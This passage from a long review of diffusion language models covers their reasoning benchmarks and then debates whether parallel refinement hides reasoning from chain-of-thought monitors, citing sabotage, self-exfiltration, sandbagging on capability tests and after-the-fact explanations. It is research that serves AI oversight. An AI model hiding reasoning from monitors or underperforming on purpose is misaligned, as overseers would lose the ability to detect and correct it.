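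| GPT-2 medium (355M), implicit | 96.1 | 96.4 | – | 21.9 |
| GPT-2 medium, chain of thought | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.9 |
| GPT-2 large (774M), chain of thought | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 44.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), prompted only | 42.8 | 4.5 | 75.8 | 61.5 |
| Diffusion of Thought, trained from scratch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Diffusion of Thought on Plaid (1.3B) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 32.6 |
| The same, one line per round | 100 | 100 | 100 | 37.7 |
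| Diffusion of Thought on SEDD small (170M) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 45.3 |
| Diffusion of Thought on SEDD medium (424M) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53.5 |

SEDD is a discrete diffusion model. On GSM8K, the smaller SEDD model slightly beat an autoregressive model 4.6 times its size. Accuracy rose with the number of denoising steps, and SEDD medium overtook GPT-2 medium at 32 steps. However, it solved only about one problem every two seconds, compared with one per second for GPT-2 medium. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised SEDD medium's score to 59.4 percent.

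The method was fastest on multiplication, where it needed only one denoising step and ran up to 27 times as fast as GPT-2 writing a chain of thought. In a single step, the network produces the working and the answer together, so it couldn't refine either one or use the written working to reach the answer. GPT-2 small almost never got a five-digit product right when it answered without writing any working. Training on written steps therefore seems to have taught the diffusion model to multiply, even though it didn't use the written steps when answering.

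### Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought

Diffusion of Thought learned from worked solutions written in the usual order. *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DCoLT, a method that trains a model without them. The paper borrows the term "lateral thinking" for reasoning that starts from scattered ideas and puts them in order later. DCoLT treats every denoising step as an action and rewards the whole series of actions based only on the final answer.

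For each question, the model generates a group of complete trajectories. A trajectory earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, and the drafts in between are not scored. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each trajectory's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model to make every step of an above-average trajectory more likely and every step of a below-average one less likely.

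In a masked model such as LLaDA, a step involves two choices: which blanks to fill, and what to put in them. Huang and colleagues replace LLaDA's usual confidence rule with a small added network that gives each blank a score. The sampler draws the positions one after another, each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score among the blanks still left. The probability of a step is then

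p(step) = p(choice of positions) × p(tokens at those positions)

and training adjusts both factors.

The cleanest comparison tests SEDD and GPT-2, each with about 400 million parameters, on 4 × 4 Sudokus. Initial training brought them to similar scores, 72.3 percent for SEDD and 70.5 for GPT-2. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, SEDD rose to 96.2 percent, while GPT-2, writing a chain of thought, rose to 74.6. SEDD also learned to fill in the cells that follow directly from the given digits before the harder ones, which the version without reinforcement learning didn't do. On grade-school maths the gain was smaller, with SEDD at 57.0 percent against 53.5 for the same model trained by Diffusion of Thought.

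LLaDA improved on every test:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 78.3 | 38.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| LLaDA 8B with DCoLT | 88.1 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, autoregressive | 88.2 | 51.7 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 7B, autoregressive | – | – | 66.1 | 65.4 |

MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests. An earlier method that applied reinforcement learning to LLaDA's finished text, ignoring the intermediate steps, had reached 82.1 percent on GSM8K. In a shorter run with 64 denoising steps, freezing LLaDA and training only the network that picks positions raised GSM8K accuracy from 47.3 to 69.2 percent. The order of filling matters a great deal when the model fills several blanks at once.

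The scores in the table are weaker evidence for lateral thinking than they look. Huang and colleagues got them by generating 256 tokens in 256 steps, in blocks of eight tokens, so the model placed one token per step and could depart from left-to-right order only within a block. The table mostly shows that reinforcement learning works on a diffusion model.

Huang and colleagues say several times that the intermediate steps needn't be grammatical. In their examples, numbers, units and the names of things tend to appear first, and words like "of" and "the" fill in around them. These early drafts are ungrammatical because most of the text is missing, rather than because the model has developed a private language. The point still holds for the training method, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Nothing in it keeps the drafts, or even the reasoning in the finished text, readable.

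### Keeping only the better draft

Yu and colleagues (October 2026) question the repair claim because each change to a draft can look sensible on its own without improving the draft as a whole. Their model, DRLM, therefore uses one network both to revise a draft and to judge the result.

Training resembles DiffusionGemma's in that the model receives text corrupted with random tokens and makes a prediction at every position. To solve a problem, the model starts from random tokens and writes a complete draft. In each later round, it partly scrambles a copy of its best draft, revises every position at once over a few passes, and scores the result. The new draft replaces the old one only if it scores better.

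Scoring takes some care, because the network is biased towards whatever it finds on the page. In training, a token already in place is often correct, so the network has learned to trust it. Shown "2 + 3 = 6", it may prefer 6 simply because 6 is there. Yu and colleagues correct for this exactly. Suppose the network gives the existing token probability d, and a correct token is κ times as likely as any particular wrong one to leave that token on the page. The support from the rest of the text is then

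support = d / (d + κ(1 − d))

If κ is 10 and the context favours 5 over 6 by five to one, the network still gives 6 a probability of two thirds. The formula converts this back to one sixth. A draft's score, called its energy, is the sum of −log(support) over all positions, and lower is better.

With 6 million parameters, DRLM solved 87.6 percent of four-number Countdown problems and 44.4 percent of five-number ones. It also solved 93.9 percent of Sudoku-Extreme, a much harder set of puzzles, and found a shortest path through 73.0 percent of large mazes. LLaMA 13B, fine-tuned on the same data, solved 1.6 percent of the Sudokus and 1.5 percent of the mazes.

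The most useful result for the repair claim comes from removing the judging step, so that the model accepted every new draft. Its score fell from 93.9 to 68.6 percent on Sudoku-Extreme and from 44.4 to 24.0 percent on five-number Countdown, close to where it stood after the first round, so repeated revision added almost nothing by itself. Starting afresh each round and keeping the best draft recovered part of the loss, with scores of 77.0 and 30.6 percent. Building on earlier drafts therefore helps, provided the model can distinguish better drafts from worse ones.

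The claimed lead over earlier diffusion models is less certain. Yu and colleagues report that a 6-million-parameter MGDM scored 5.8 percent on five-number Countdown, but its developers had reported 27.0 percent for that size. On mazes, two specialised networks outperformed DRLM, scoring 74.5 and 85.3 percent. Those networks pass hidden numerical states from round to round, whereas DRLM passes only a draft that people can read.

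All these puzzle solvers are small and trained only on their own puzzle. *LaDiR* (2025) tests a method at 8 billion parameters, applying diffusion to vectors instead of tokens. On four-number Countdown, the method beat a fine-tuned LLaMA 8B by more than 25 percent and a fine-tuned LLaDA 8B by more than 20. If those margins are close to the exact figures, LLaDA's lead over LLaMA was small, and MGDM's advantage over autoregressive models doesn't automatically carry over to a general-purpose masked model.

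### When each step needs the one before

*Beyond Surface Reasoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that parallel decoding conflicts with step-by-step reasoning, and calls this the Parallel–Sequential Contradiction. If step five of a calculation uses the result of step four, a model that writes both at once has to guess step five. Training penalizes uncertain guesses, which pushes the model to write the steps in order.

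Their proof depends on defining a task as serial if a tiny change to the first step makes the original outcome of every later step vanishingly unlikely. It concludes that predicting far ahead is harder in serial tasks than in tasks where some later step is stable, which is close to what the definition already assumes. The proof also doesn't address how much a network can work out in one pass, a separate question with its own theorems. That limit is the source of the difficulty in arithmetic, where the problem fixes the answer completely and a perfect calculator would have no uncertainty about step five.

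Chen and colleagues' experiments with LLaDA and Dream are stronger evidence. Asked to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0, a model may produce the quadratic formula and the solution x = −1 within the same few steps. On problems it can't answer directly, it goes back to working roughly left to right. On BigGSM, a harder set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy for an 80-token solution fell by over 10 percent with 64 denoising steps and by about 40 percent with 32. Extra steps helped only up to about 512. Chen and colleagues say that too many steps can even do harm, but the drop they report, from 44.92 to 44.43 percent, is too small to rely on.

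Asking the models to check their work achieved little. The revised reasoning was over 95 percent similar in meaning to the original, and about a tenth of the attempts at reflection ended in an error. Telling LLaDA to think step by step cut its BigGSM score from 48.0 to 35.6 percent, while a prompt designed to encourage parallel work raised it to 55.7 percent. The failure to self-correct is partly due to LLaDA's sampler, which can't change a token once it has placed it. DiffusionGemma can change placed tokens, so the failure is weaker evidence about its ability to self-correct.

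Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, accept the finding but attribute it to the training data, since people write solutions in order and models learn from what people write. They used another language model to measure how much easier each passage is to predict when the earlier ones are visible. In a standard mathematical reasoning dataset, this dependence grew as the solutions went on.

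They therefore built about 100,000 examples in which three independent attempts at a problem stand side by side, followed by a summary with the correct answer. Some of the attempts contain mistakes. During generation, the sampler has to fill in all three attempts at the same rate. For comparison, they trained a second copy of Dream on the same attempts arranged as ordinary sequential text. Accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, was:

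| Tokens placed per step | Sequential training | Parallel training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| 2 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 60.9 |

Parallel training helps, and it helps more as the model runs faster. But accuracy falls by more than 20 points from the first row to the last, and with LLaDA the two kinds of training differed by no more than 2.4 points. The method also leaves the supposed contradiction largely unresolved. Each attempt is still a chain in which each step depends on the previous one, and the parallel part is running three chains and comparing their answers. With a single chain and the same total length, Dream scored 75.4 percent.

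DiffusionGemma, one of the newest models, places about 20 tokens per pass and still solves most of AIME 2026, a test far too hard for LLaDA or Dream. This contradicts the strongest form of the sceptics' claim, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that a model needs at least as many denoising steps as tokens to reason well. Training a model to finish in few steps evidently greatly reduces the number of steps it needs, but doesn't remove the limit, since the same model does better still when it generates one token at a time.

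### Which problems gain

The best comparison across different kinds of problem comes from Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models: An Experimental Analysis*, who ran eight tests under one protocol and report each model's best setting. Four of the tests, in percent correct:

| Model | Sudoku | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, autoregressive | 8 | 87.4 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
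| Dream 7B, whole canvas | 75 | 77.8 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| LLaDA 8B, whole canvas | 46 | 65.4 | 33.5 | 40.6 |
| LLaDA 1.5 8B, in blocks | 28 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| Fast-dLLM 7B, in blocks | 1 | 83.4 | 69.5 | 49.0 |

Dream's Sudoku score is hard to attribute to knowledge, because Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an older relative of the Qwen3 model that solved 8 percent. The models that write in blocks did better than the whole-canvas models at arithmetic but lost most or all of that advantage at Sudoku. We would expect this pattern if Sudoku rewards being able to fill any cell at any time, though the models also differ in their training, so block length may not be the only cause.

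A problem's parts need not be independent for diffusion to suit it. The cells of a Sudoku depend on one another as tightly as the lines of a proof, but the order in which they become solvable changes from puzzle to puzzle and has nothing to do with reading order. A model that must write the top left cell first has to work out much of the grid before it writes anything. In a word problem, the order of writing is usually a good order for solving too, so a model gains little from being free to depart from it. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) finds that the problems a model can solve in free order are largely a subset of those it can solve from left to right.

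Parallel refinement is faster when parts of the output are independent. *DAPD* (2026) gave LLaDA several unrelated questions in one prompt and used a sampler that looks for tokens with little effect on one another. The model answered the questions together in 3.8 times fewer steps, with no loss of accuracy. *Divide and Conquer* (2026) reports that distant clusters of blanks within a single maths solution also hardly affected each other, so the sampler could safely fill them together.

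Programming gains least from generating tokens in parallel. Bertolani and colleagues found that accuracy on programming tests rose almost in proportion to the number of steps, up to one token per step, while arithmetic accuracy suffered a little less from using fewer steps. At one token per step, a whole-canvas model needs a great deal of computation. Dream used about 1,200 times as much as Qwen3 8B on GSM8K, because it recomputed the full sequence on each of roughly 1,000 passes.

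Writing in blocks removes most of that overhead, but it also limits how far the model can depart from reading order when it reasons. A complete Sudoku grid fits easily into one of DiffusionGemma's 256-token canvases, but a long chain of thought spans many, and the model can't go back to an earlier canvas to fix a mistake.

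## Arguments for and against the claim that parallel refinement hides reasoning

A model that can revise a whole canvas may also be able to reason without leaving a readable record. This matters because AI developers already read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Researchers who worry about diffusion and those who worry less start from the same argument about why a chain of thought is informative.

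### Why hard reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out that argument. The paper has 41 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, and some have since written on different sides of the diffusion question. Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda advised on Google DeepMind's audit of DiffusionGemma. Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote a more sceptical paper from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

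A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. During a pass, each layer takes results from the layer below, at the current position and at earlier ones. Information can't move back down the stack, so the model has to turn a result from the top layer into a token before the lower layers can use it in the next pass. In a model with 60 layers, any calculation that needs more than 60 layers of work in sequence must therefore go through written tokens, however long the text is. In the sum about Tom's pens, an autoregressive model writes the 12 and then uses it to get 17.

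In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak calls this limit "serendipitous". It is a side effect of the transformer design, and other designs may not have it.

To get from this limit to a safety benefit, four things have to be true:

1. The dangerous behaviour takes more serial reasoning than the model can do in one pass.
2. Tokens are the only way to get a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom.
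3. The tokens mean the same to the model as they do to a human reader.
4. The model writes down the part of its reasoning that would reveal the danger.

Only the premise that tokens are the sole route follows from the transformer's design. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself to other computers, probably require long planning, but they call this an open question. They expect tokens to keep their ordinary meanings because a model that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words as people do, though later training could change that.

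A model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its internal layers. Models often write out reasoning they could have done silently, and a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading it. But if the model didn't need to write anything, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is only weak evidence that there was none.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found this gap in practice. They gave four autoregressive models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families hard classification tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's details. They counted a chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right answer without one. Then they compared prompts with and without a single fact, such as the patient's sex. If the model succeeds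 at rate p₁ with the fact and p₀ without it, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the correct answers that the fact must have influenced. With invented figures of 50 percent and 40 percent, R is 20 percent, and an informative chain of thought should mention the fact's influence in at least a fifth of the correct answers.

On a difficult diagnosis task, sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24 percent. The models almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write out one part of a task but not another. For example, it might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, then account for the patient's age within a single pass.

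They expect chains of thought to become reliable when what a monitor is looking for requires many sequential passes. An earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues, which very likely met this condition, found almost perfect monitoring. The diagnosis results come from harmless tasks, and being influenced by a patient's sex is very different from hiding a plan. But the results show that the text can leave out important influences even in models that write strictly from left to right, so the standard diffusion models have to match is imperfect.

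### The case that diffusion hides more

In May 2025, the day after Google announced its Gemini Diffusion demo, someone with little hands-on experience of safety techniques posted *Which AI Safety techniques will be ineffective against diffusion models?* on the forum LessWrong. The poster asked whether chain-of-thought monitoring could work on diffusion models or whether the intermediate states would be "too incoherent to monitor". One commenter guessed that the method wouldn't carry over very well.

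In a longer discussion, *Gemini Diffusion watch this space*, a commenter cited Peter Barnett's remark that there is no clear way to get a faithful chain of thought from a diffusion model. The commenter also compared the model's backtracking to "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read. These were intuitions about a model that nobody in the discussion could examine internally. The person who replied to the first post said they had no deep technical knowledge.

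The argument about transformers assumes that only tokens pass from the top of the network back to the bottom. But in continuous diffusion, the states between steps are vectors, and DiffusionGemma passes vectors along with its tokens. If those vectors hold results that nobody can read, the model could use all of its passes on a canvas, up to 48, as one long hidden calculation.

Reasoning could also be hard to follow because later text can shape earlier text. In an autoregressive model, the answer usually comes after the chain of thought, so the model can use what it has written to work out the answer. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning?*, a follow-up to Google DeepMind's audit, points out that a diffusion model could instead reach the answer over several passes and then fill in a chain of thought to match the format of its training data. An autoregressive model can also justify an answer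 after the fact, but any answer it has before it starts writing must be one it can find in a single pass.

A monitor that reads only the finished text also misses everything the model overwrote. If the model drafts a number it needs for the rest of a calculation and then replaces it, the final text contains no trace of the original number.

In the Redwood Research paper *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) go further, suspecting that diffusion models will reason much less legibly even if only tokens pass between steps, as in LLaDA. The reasoning happens all over the text at once, and the drafts are likely to look garbled in ways that make it hard to track. A model that produces many tokens per pass may also learn to write in a way that people find hard to follow, even if every token is an ordinary word.

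They therefore consider a stricter rule, under which a model's states would count as readable only if it wrote a little at a time. A sentence per pass seems fine to them, and 10,000 tokens per pass seems concerning. DiffusionGemma's 256-token canvas, which holds a long paragraph, falls in between. But they also mention that a model with room for only a few tokens has more reason to pack hidden meaning into each one.

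Sheffield and colleagues are more worried about designs that pass vectors as well. They think Google DeepMind's work on reading DiffusionGemma's vectors is worthwhile, but doubt that examining a model's internals can fully replace a human-readable chain of thought. They also expect it to work less well on larger models.

The case that parallel refinement hides reasoning is mostly about what the designs allow, and it is weakest on what models actually do. Sheffield and colleagues present their view of token-only diffusion as a suspicion and don't test it. A garbled draft may be harmless, as in Huang and colleagues' examples, where most of the words were still missing. Whoever runs a model can also save its drafts.

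### Readable states and reconstructable reasoning

These worries combine two problems that Engels and colleagues separate in their audit. Variable transparency is whether we can understand snapshots of a model's computation. Algorithmic transparency is whether we can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a simple example of the difference. Suppose one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7". Both are clear, and we can reasonably conclude that the model changed its best guess, but we would have to do more work to find out why.

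In an autoregressive chain of thought, the two kinds of transparency usually go together. The model has learned from people's written reasoning, so it tends to write out the steps as well as the results. In a forum post about the audit, Engels, McDougall and colleagues add that the model produces its reasoning in order, so we know its state at every token and can infer something about why it produced that token. The missing influences in the diagnosis experiment show that such inferences can still be wrong.

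Unreadable vectors can reduce variable transparency. Text that forms out of order can mainly reduce algorithmic transparency, because a reader may understand each draft without knowing what caused the changes between drafts. Saving the drafts helps only partly, since the reader can recover a number that the model overwrote but still has to work out what the model used it for.

How much this matters depends on what the monitor has to find out. To tell whether a program cheats on its tests, the monitor may only need to find a plan to cheat on the canvas, whenever the model wrote it. But wrong answers on a test of dangerous abilities look the same whether the model lacks the ability or is underperforming on purpose. The monitor then has to determine what caused the answers, and a coherent explanation that the model wrote afterwards could be misleading.

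### The case that reasoning stays readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a diffusion model's drafts get their meaning from human text. They expect an intermediate state to be understandable if training directly pushes it to imitate human writing or look good to people, and gives it little reason to become anything else. Ordinary diffusion training fits both conditions well because it scores each prediction only on how well it matches the original text, not on how useful it is to a later step.

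For this reason, they consider the drafts of diffusion models more interpretable than the chains of thought of today's reasoning models. Reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model's chain of thought for helping to solve problems, which could gradually make it less like ordinary language, though they think this effect is still weak.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in a footnote that their ranking holds only if training applies a single denoising step before it scores the output. Training that applied several steps would also shape the drafts to be useful to later steps. The original LLaDA meets this condition, but some models trained for reasoning don't. DCoLT rewards whole denoising trajectories for a correct final answer, and DiffusionGemma's second training stage also works on whole trajectories. Both can reinforce a draft because of what it leads to, whether or not it makes sense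 to a reader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could reply, as they do for reasoning models, that such training is still a small influence compared with learning from human text, but then diffusion drafts would no longer rank above ordinary chains of thought.

In doubtful cases, researchers can test for hidden reasoning by replacing an intermediate state with a paraphrase that means the same to people, then checking whether the model performs worse. A drop in performance suggests that the model was using something in the original that people can't see, though an unfamiliar style can also cause a drop. The test works only where researchers can turn the paraphrase back into a state that the model accepts, which is easier for a canvas of tokens than for vectors.

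DiffusionGemma's vectors are the hardest case. Each is a weighted average of token embeddings, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability, so it amounts to a blend of candidate words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think similar blends in autoregressive models should count as interpretable, because they consist of tokens and the training is unchanged. They concede that blends could be harder to use. Two candidates at each of ten positions give 1,024 possible texts. However, they cite a finding that only a few lines of reasoning matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues don't count blends as readable, because the text a model first learns from never contains mixtures of words.

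Neither argument settles the matter for DiffusionGemma. Its training changed when the conversion from Gemma 4 taught it to take blends as input, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reason doesn't fully apply. But a model can use an unfamiliar kind of input in a way that people understand. Engels and colleagues could reduce each vector to a few likely tokens without hurting performance. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning?* reports rare cases in which the rest of the blend mattered, but even then the rest contained recognisable candidate words.

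Diffusion also gives a monitor more to read, because a saved trajectory shows the order in which predictions appeared and the alternatives to each one. Engels and colleagues suggest showing a monitor the most likely tokens from each draft, which they say could make diffusion models easier to monitor than autoregressive ones. They add that explanations written after the fact should be easier to study, because if the answer converges after one step and a convincing explanation takes many more, the model probably used a shortcut. A commenter in the 2025 discussion of Gemini Diffusion also hoped that iterative refinement would create new opportunities for interpretability.

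A monitor that read all the drafts would need a lot of compute. DiffusionGemma's average output with thinking takes about 16 canvases, and at 12 steps each the drafts come to about 49,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 in the finished text. That count excludes the alternative tokens considered at each position. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this and haven't used such a monitor in production.

The argument about hard reasoning also partly holds because long outputs are still generated block by block. In *Gemini Diffusion watch this space*, one commenter objected that diffusion models are in practice autoregressive for any substantial amount of text. This is true of DiffusionGemma between canvases, where only finished tokens carry over, so reasoning that continues from one canvas to the next has to pass through text. Engels and colleagues say this may partly explain why monitors did about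 as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. The need to pass through text doesn't apply to reasoning that fits inside one canvas, and longer canvases can hold more reasoning.

Engels and colleagues, the audit team, concede in their post that algorithmic transparency is "much lower for a text diffusion model" by default. They identified some of the ways DiffusionGemma builds its answers but still consider it less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise accept that a diffusion model may lose the explanation a chain of thought often provides, even if each of the model's states is readable.

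Engels and colleagues also say that their case that the model's states are readable is "not airtight". Calling a vector interpretable because it resembles a few familiar words could lead people to mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless. The favourable evidence comes mainly from one model, which began as an autoregressive model trained on ordinary text. A diffusion model trained in another way might use its drafts and vectors differently.

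### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that a diffusion model's reasoning is harder to reconstruct within a canvas. Their remaining disagreement turns on these factual questions:

1. How much serial computation can a diffusion model do between states that people can read? If it is only about one pass, the argument about transformers applies almost unchanged.
2. What information passes from one denoising step to the next? DiffusionGemma's vectors might hold only candidate words, or also results that no word expresses.
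3. Does the model settle its answer before it writes the reasoning?
4. In what order does it fix its tokens? A model that is free to write in any order may still work mostly from left to right.
5. What do the intermediate drafts show that the finished text doesn't, and does the model need it to reach the answer?
6. Does a monitor that reads only the output learn less from a diffusion model than from a similar autoregressive one?
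7. Will the findings hold for larger models, longer canvases and much heavier reinforcement learning?

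## How much serial computation can happen between readable states

The argument that hard reasoning has to pass through text applies to a diffusion model only if the model can do little sequential work between readable states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues devised a measure of this work called opaque serial depth.

### The longest unreadable path

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much work a network can do in sequence by its circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They treat a network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a simple function to one. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Counting layers instead would require developers to agree on what a layer is. An attention layer, for example, does more operations in sequence than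 a plain matrix multiplication.

Gates that don't depend on one another's results can run at the same time, so they don't add depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the first round can add four pairs, the second can add two pairs, and the third can add the last pair. A sum of n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up.

One of their examples is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by four weights in parallel and applies a simple function to each result, for a depth of 2. The second has a depth of 4, with 1 for multiplying, 2 for adding up four products and 1 for applying the function again. The output has a depth of 3, with 1 for multiplying and 2 for adding. The whole network has a depth of 9.

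Different circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest one. Circuits of unreasonable size don't count, since otherwise an enormous lookup table of every possible input and its output could pass for a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible. The published figures are therefore upper bounds, which come from adding up the operations a network performs. For Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model with 26 layers, the bound is

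depth = 4,370 + 8 × log₂(number of tokens in the context)

At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, this comes to 4,490. Doubling the context would add only 8.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth by joining all the passes of a generation into one large circuit and marking every point whose contents people can read. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one marked point to the next. In an autoregressive model every token is a marked point, so an opaque path never extends beyond a single pass, however long the chain of thought. If a model instead fed back internal vectors that nobody could read, the path would run through every pass.

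A diffusion model can fall into either group. If f is one denoising pass and the model takes k steps, then

opaque serial depth = depth(f), if people can read the states between steps

opaque serial depth ≈ k × depth(f), if they can't

The definition doesn't specify which states count as readable, so anyone using the measure has to decide that first. For DiffusionGemma, that decision matters far more than any detail of the arithmetic.

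### DiffusionGemma's two figures

Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways with an automatic tool, for a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Multiple of Gemma 4's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, autoregressive | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

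The small increase in the second row comes from attention over the canvas, which adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the canvas length. The third row applies even if part of the state is readable. DiffusionGemma passes on both readable tokens and self-conditioning vectors, but the measure is based on the longest path, which can go through the vectors and avoid the tokens.

The 608,016 figure is also a worst case, because it assumes that the model uses all 48 steps. Engels and colleagues note that it typically stops after 12 to 16. Their two figures imply that the first step accounts for 23,571 and each later step adds about 12,400. A 12-step canvas would therefore have a depth of about 160,000, or 7.6 times Gemma 4's, and a 16-step canvas about 210,000, or 9.9 times. The count starts again with each new canvas.

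Oddly, later steps add only half as much as the first, probably because of how the tool handles a mixture of experts. For efficiency, the program sorts tokens by expert before processing them, then undoes the sort. Engels and colleagues say this adds nothing to the real depth, but the tool counts it. The figure for Gemma 4 31B, which has no experts to sort for, is only 13,750. Sorting a context of 256,000 tokens takes many more rounds than sorting a canvas of 256, so the error probably inflates Gemma 4's figure and DiffusionGemma's first step much more than the later steps. Without this error, the worst-case multiple would be higher than 28.6 and closer to 48, the number of steps.

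So 28.6 is a rough estimate, and probably low for a canvas that runs to the limit. Based on the tool's own figures, a multiple of about 8 to 10 is a better estimate for the canvases the model usually produces.

### A rule that developers can apply before training

Sheffield and colleagues keep the idea of a longest path but replace the open question of readability with a fixed standard. Under their rule, a state counts as readable only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which takes three things:

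1. The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that point in its computation. Text, code and images all qualify.
2. Its outputs there still come only from the tokens it learned in that way. Invented symbols, vectors and mixtures of tokens don't qualify.
3. Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for a network's internal activations.

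They add that training must not send gradients (the signals used to adjust a model's weights) from later passes back through the tokens. Doing so would treat the tokens as adjustable numbers and could shift their meaning in ways no human reader would recognise.

The resulting measure, NLS depth, uses a more permissive set of gates, so its figures are lower. Gemma 3 1B has an NLS depth of 1,954, compared with 4,490 on the original measure. Because the absolute numbers depend on the choice of gates, ratios between models are more informative.

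The rule divides diffusion models by what they pass from step to step:

| Model | What passes between steps | Natural-language-rooted? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, Dream | Tokens and blanks | Yes |
| Plaid | Noisy word vectors | No |
| CADD | Tokens, plus vectors from a parallel process | No |
| DiffusionGemma | Tokens, plus blends of word vectors | No |

LLaDA and Dream pass the test because each step turns one sequence of tokens into another, and the model learned what those tokens mean from human text. Their NLS depth is therefore that of one forward pass. In the other three, the vectors never corresponded clearly to anything people write, so NLS depth grows with the number of steps.

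The rule excludes blends like DiffusionGemma's even when the result happens to match a real token, because the same vector would carry a different kind of information. A token in the text a model first learned from means that this word comes next, while the matching blend would mean something like "the equivalent of a combination of plausible words".

Engels and colleagues defend the 1.1 figure with experiments on what the vectors contain. Those experiments can't change the verdict under the Redwood rule, which depends only on a model's design, its training recipe and how its developer deploys it. The rule is deliberately limited to these factors so that a developer can work out the NLS depth of a planned model before paying to train it, when choosing another design is still cheap.

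However, the rule doesn't account for how ordinary later training changes the text. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable. LLaDA would still pass after training with DCoLT, even though the reasoning of Brown-Cohen and colleagues implies that this training makes its drafts less trustworthy. The Redwood rule is therefore more useful for warning about a design early than for measuring a finished model.

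Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect the depth of ordinary models to grow by about 22 percent a year. At that pace, the jump of 8 to 10 times in the warning would take more than a decade.

The main definition omits the stricter rule capping the number of tokens per pass, because Sheffield and colleagues don't expect it to make much difference in practice. A cap would also have to specify whether it counts tokens predicted or tokens kept. LLaDA predicts every blank position on each pass but keeps only one token at its most accurate settings, so it would meet even a strict cap on tokens kept but exceed almost any cap on tokens predicted.

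Another version would drop the other conditions and limit only how much information a pass can output, so nobody would have to judge how training affected the meaning of a model's tokens. But this rule would count every language diffusion model as deep, including LLaDA, but not a model that reasons one invented symbol at a time in a code nobody understands. It would also have to close a loophole in which one pass stores thousands of bits in a cache and later passes read them out.

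### What repeated denoising can compute

A long opaque path leaves room for a long calculation, but the model may not be able to use it. Several theorems address what a series of denoising steps can compute. They describe how the number of steps must grow with problem size, so they can't give a figure for a 256-token canvas. They can still show when extra steps help.

The theorems compare models with circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. The problems such circuits can solve using only AND, OR and NOT gates form the class AC⁰. Adding gates that test whether more than a certain number of inputs are on gives the larger class TC⁰. The problems a transformer can solve in one pass fall within AC⁰ or TC⁰, depending on how precisely it stores numbers.

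Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, prove that masked diffusion has essentially the same power as a padded looped transformer. A looped transformer runs its input through the same layers repeatedly, and padding gives it blank positions to use as working space. Denoising steps correspond to loops, and the canvas corresponds to the padding. For an input of length N and a canvas whose size is at most some fixed power of N, they get these results:

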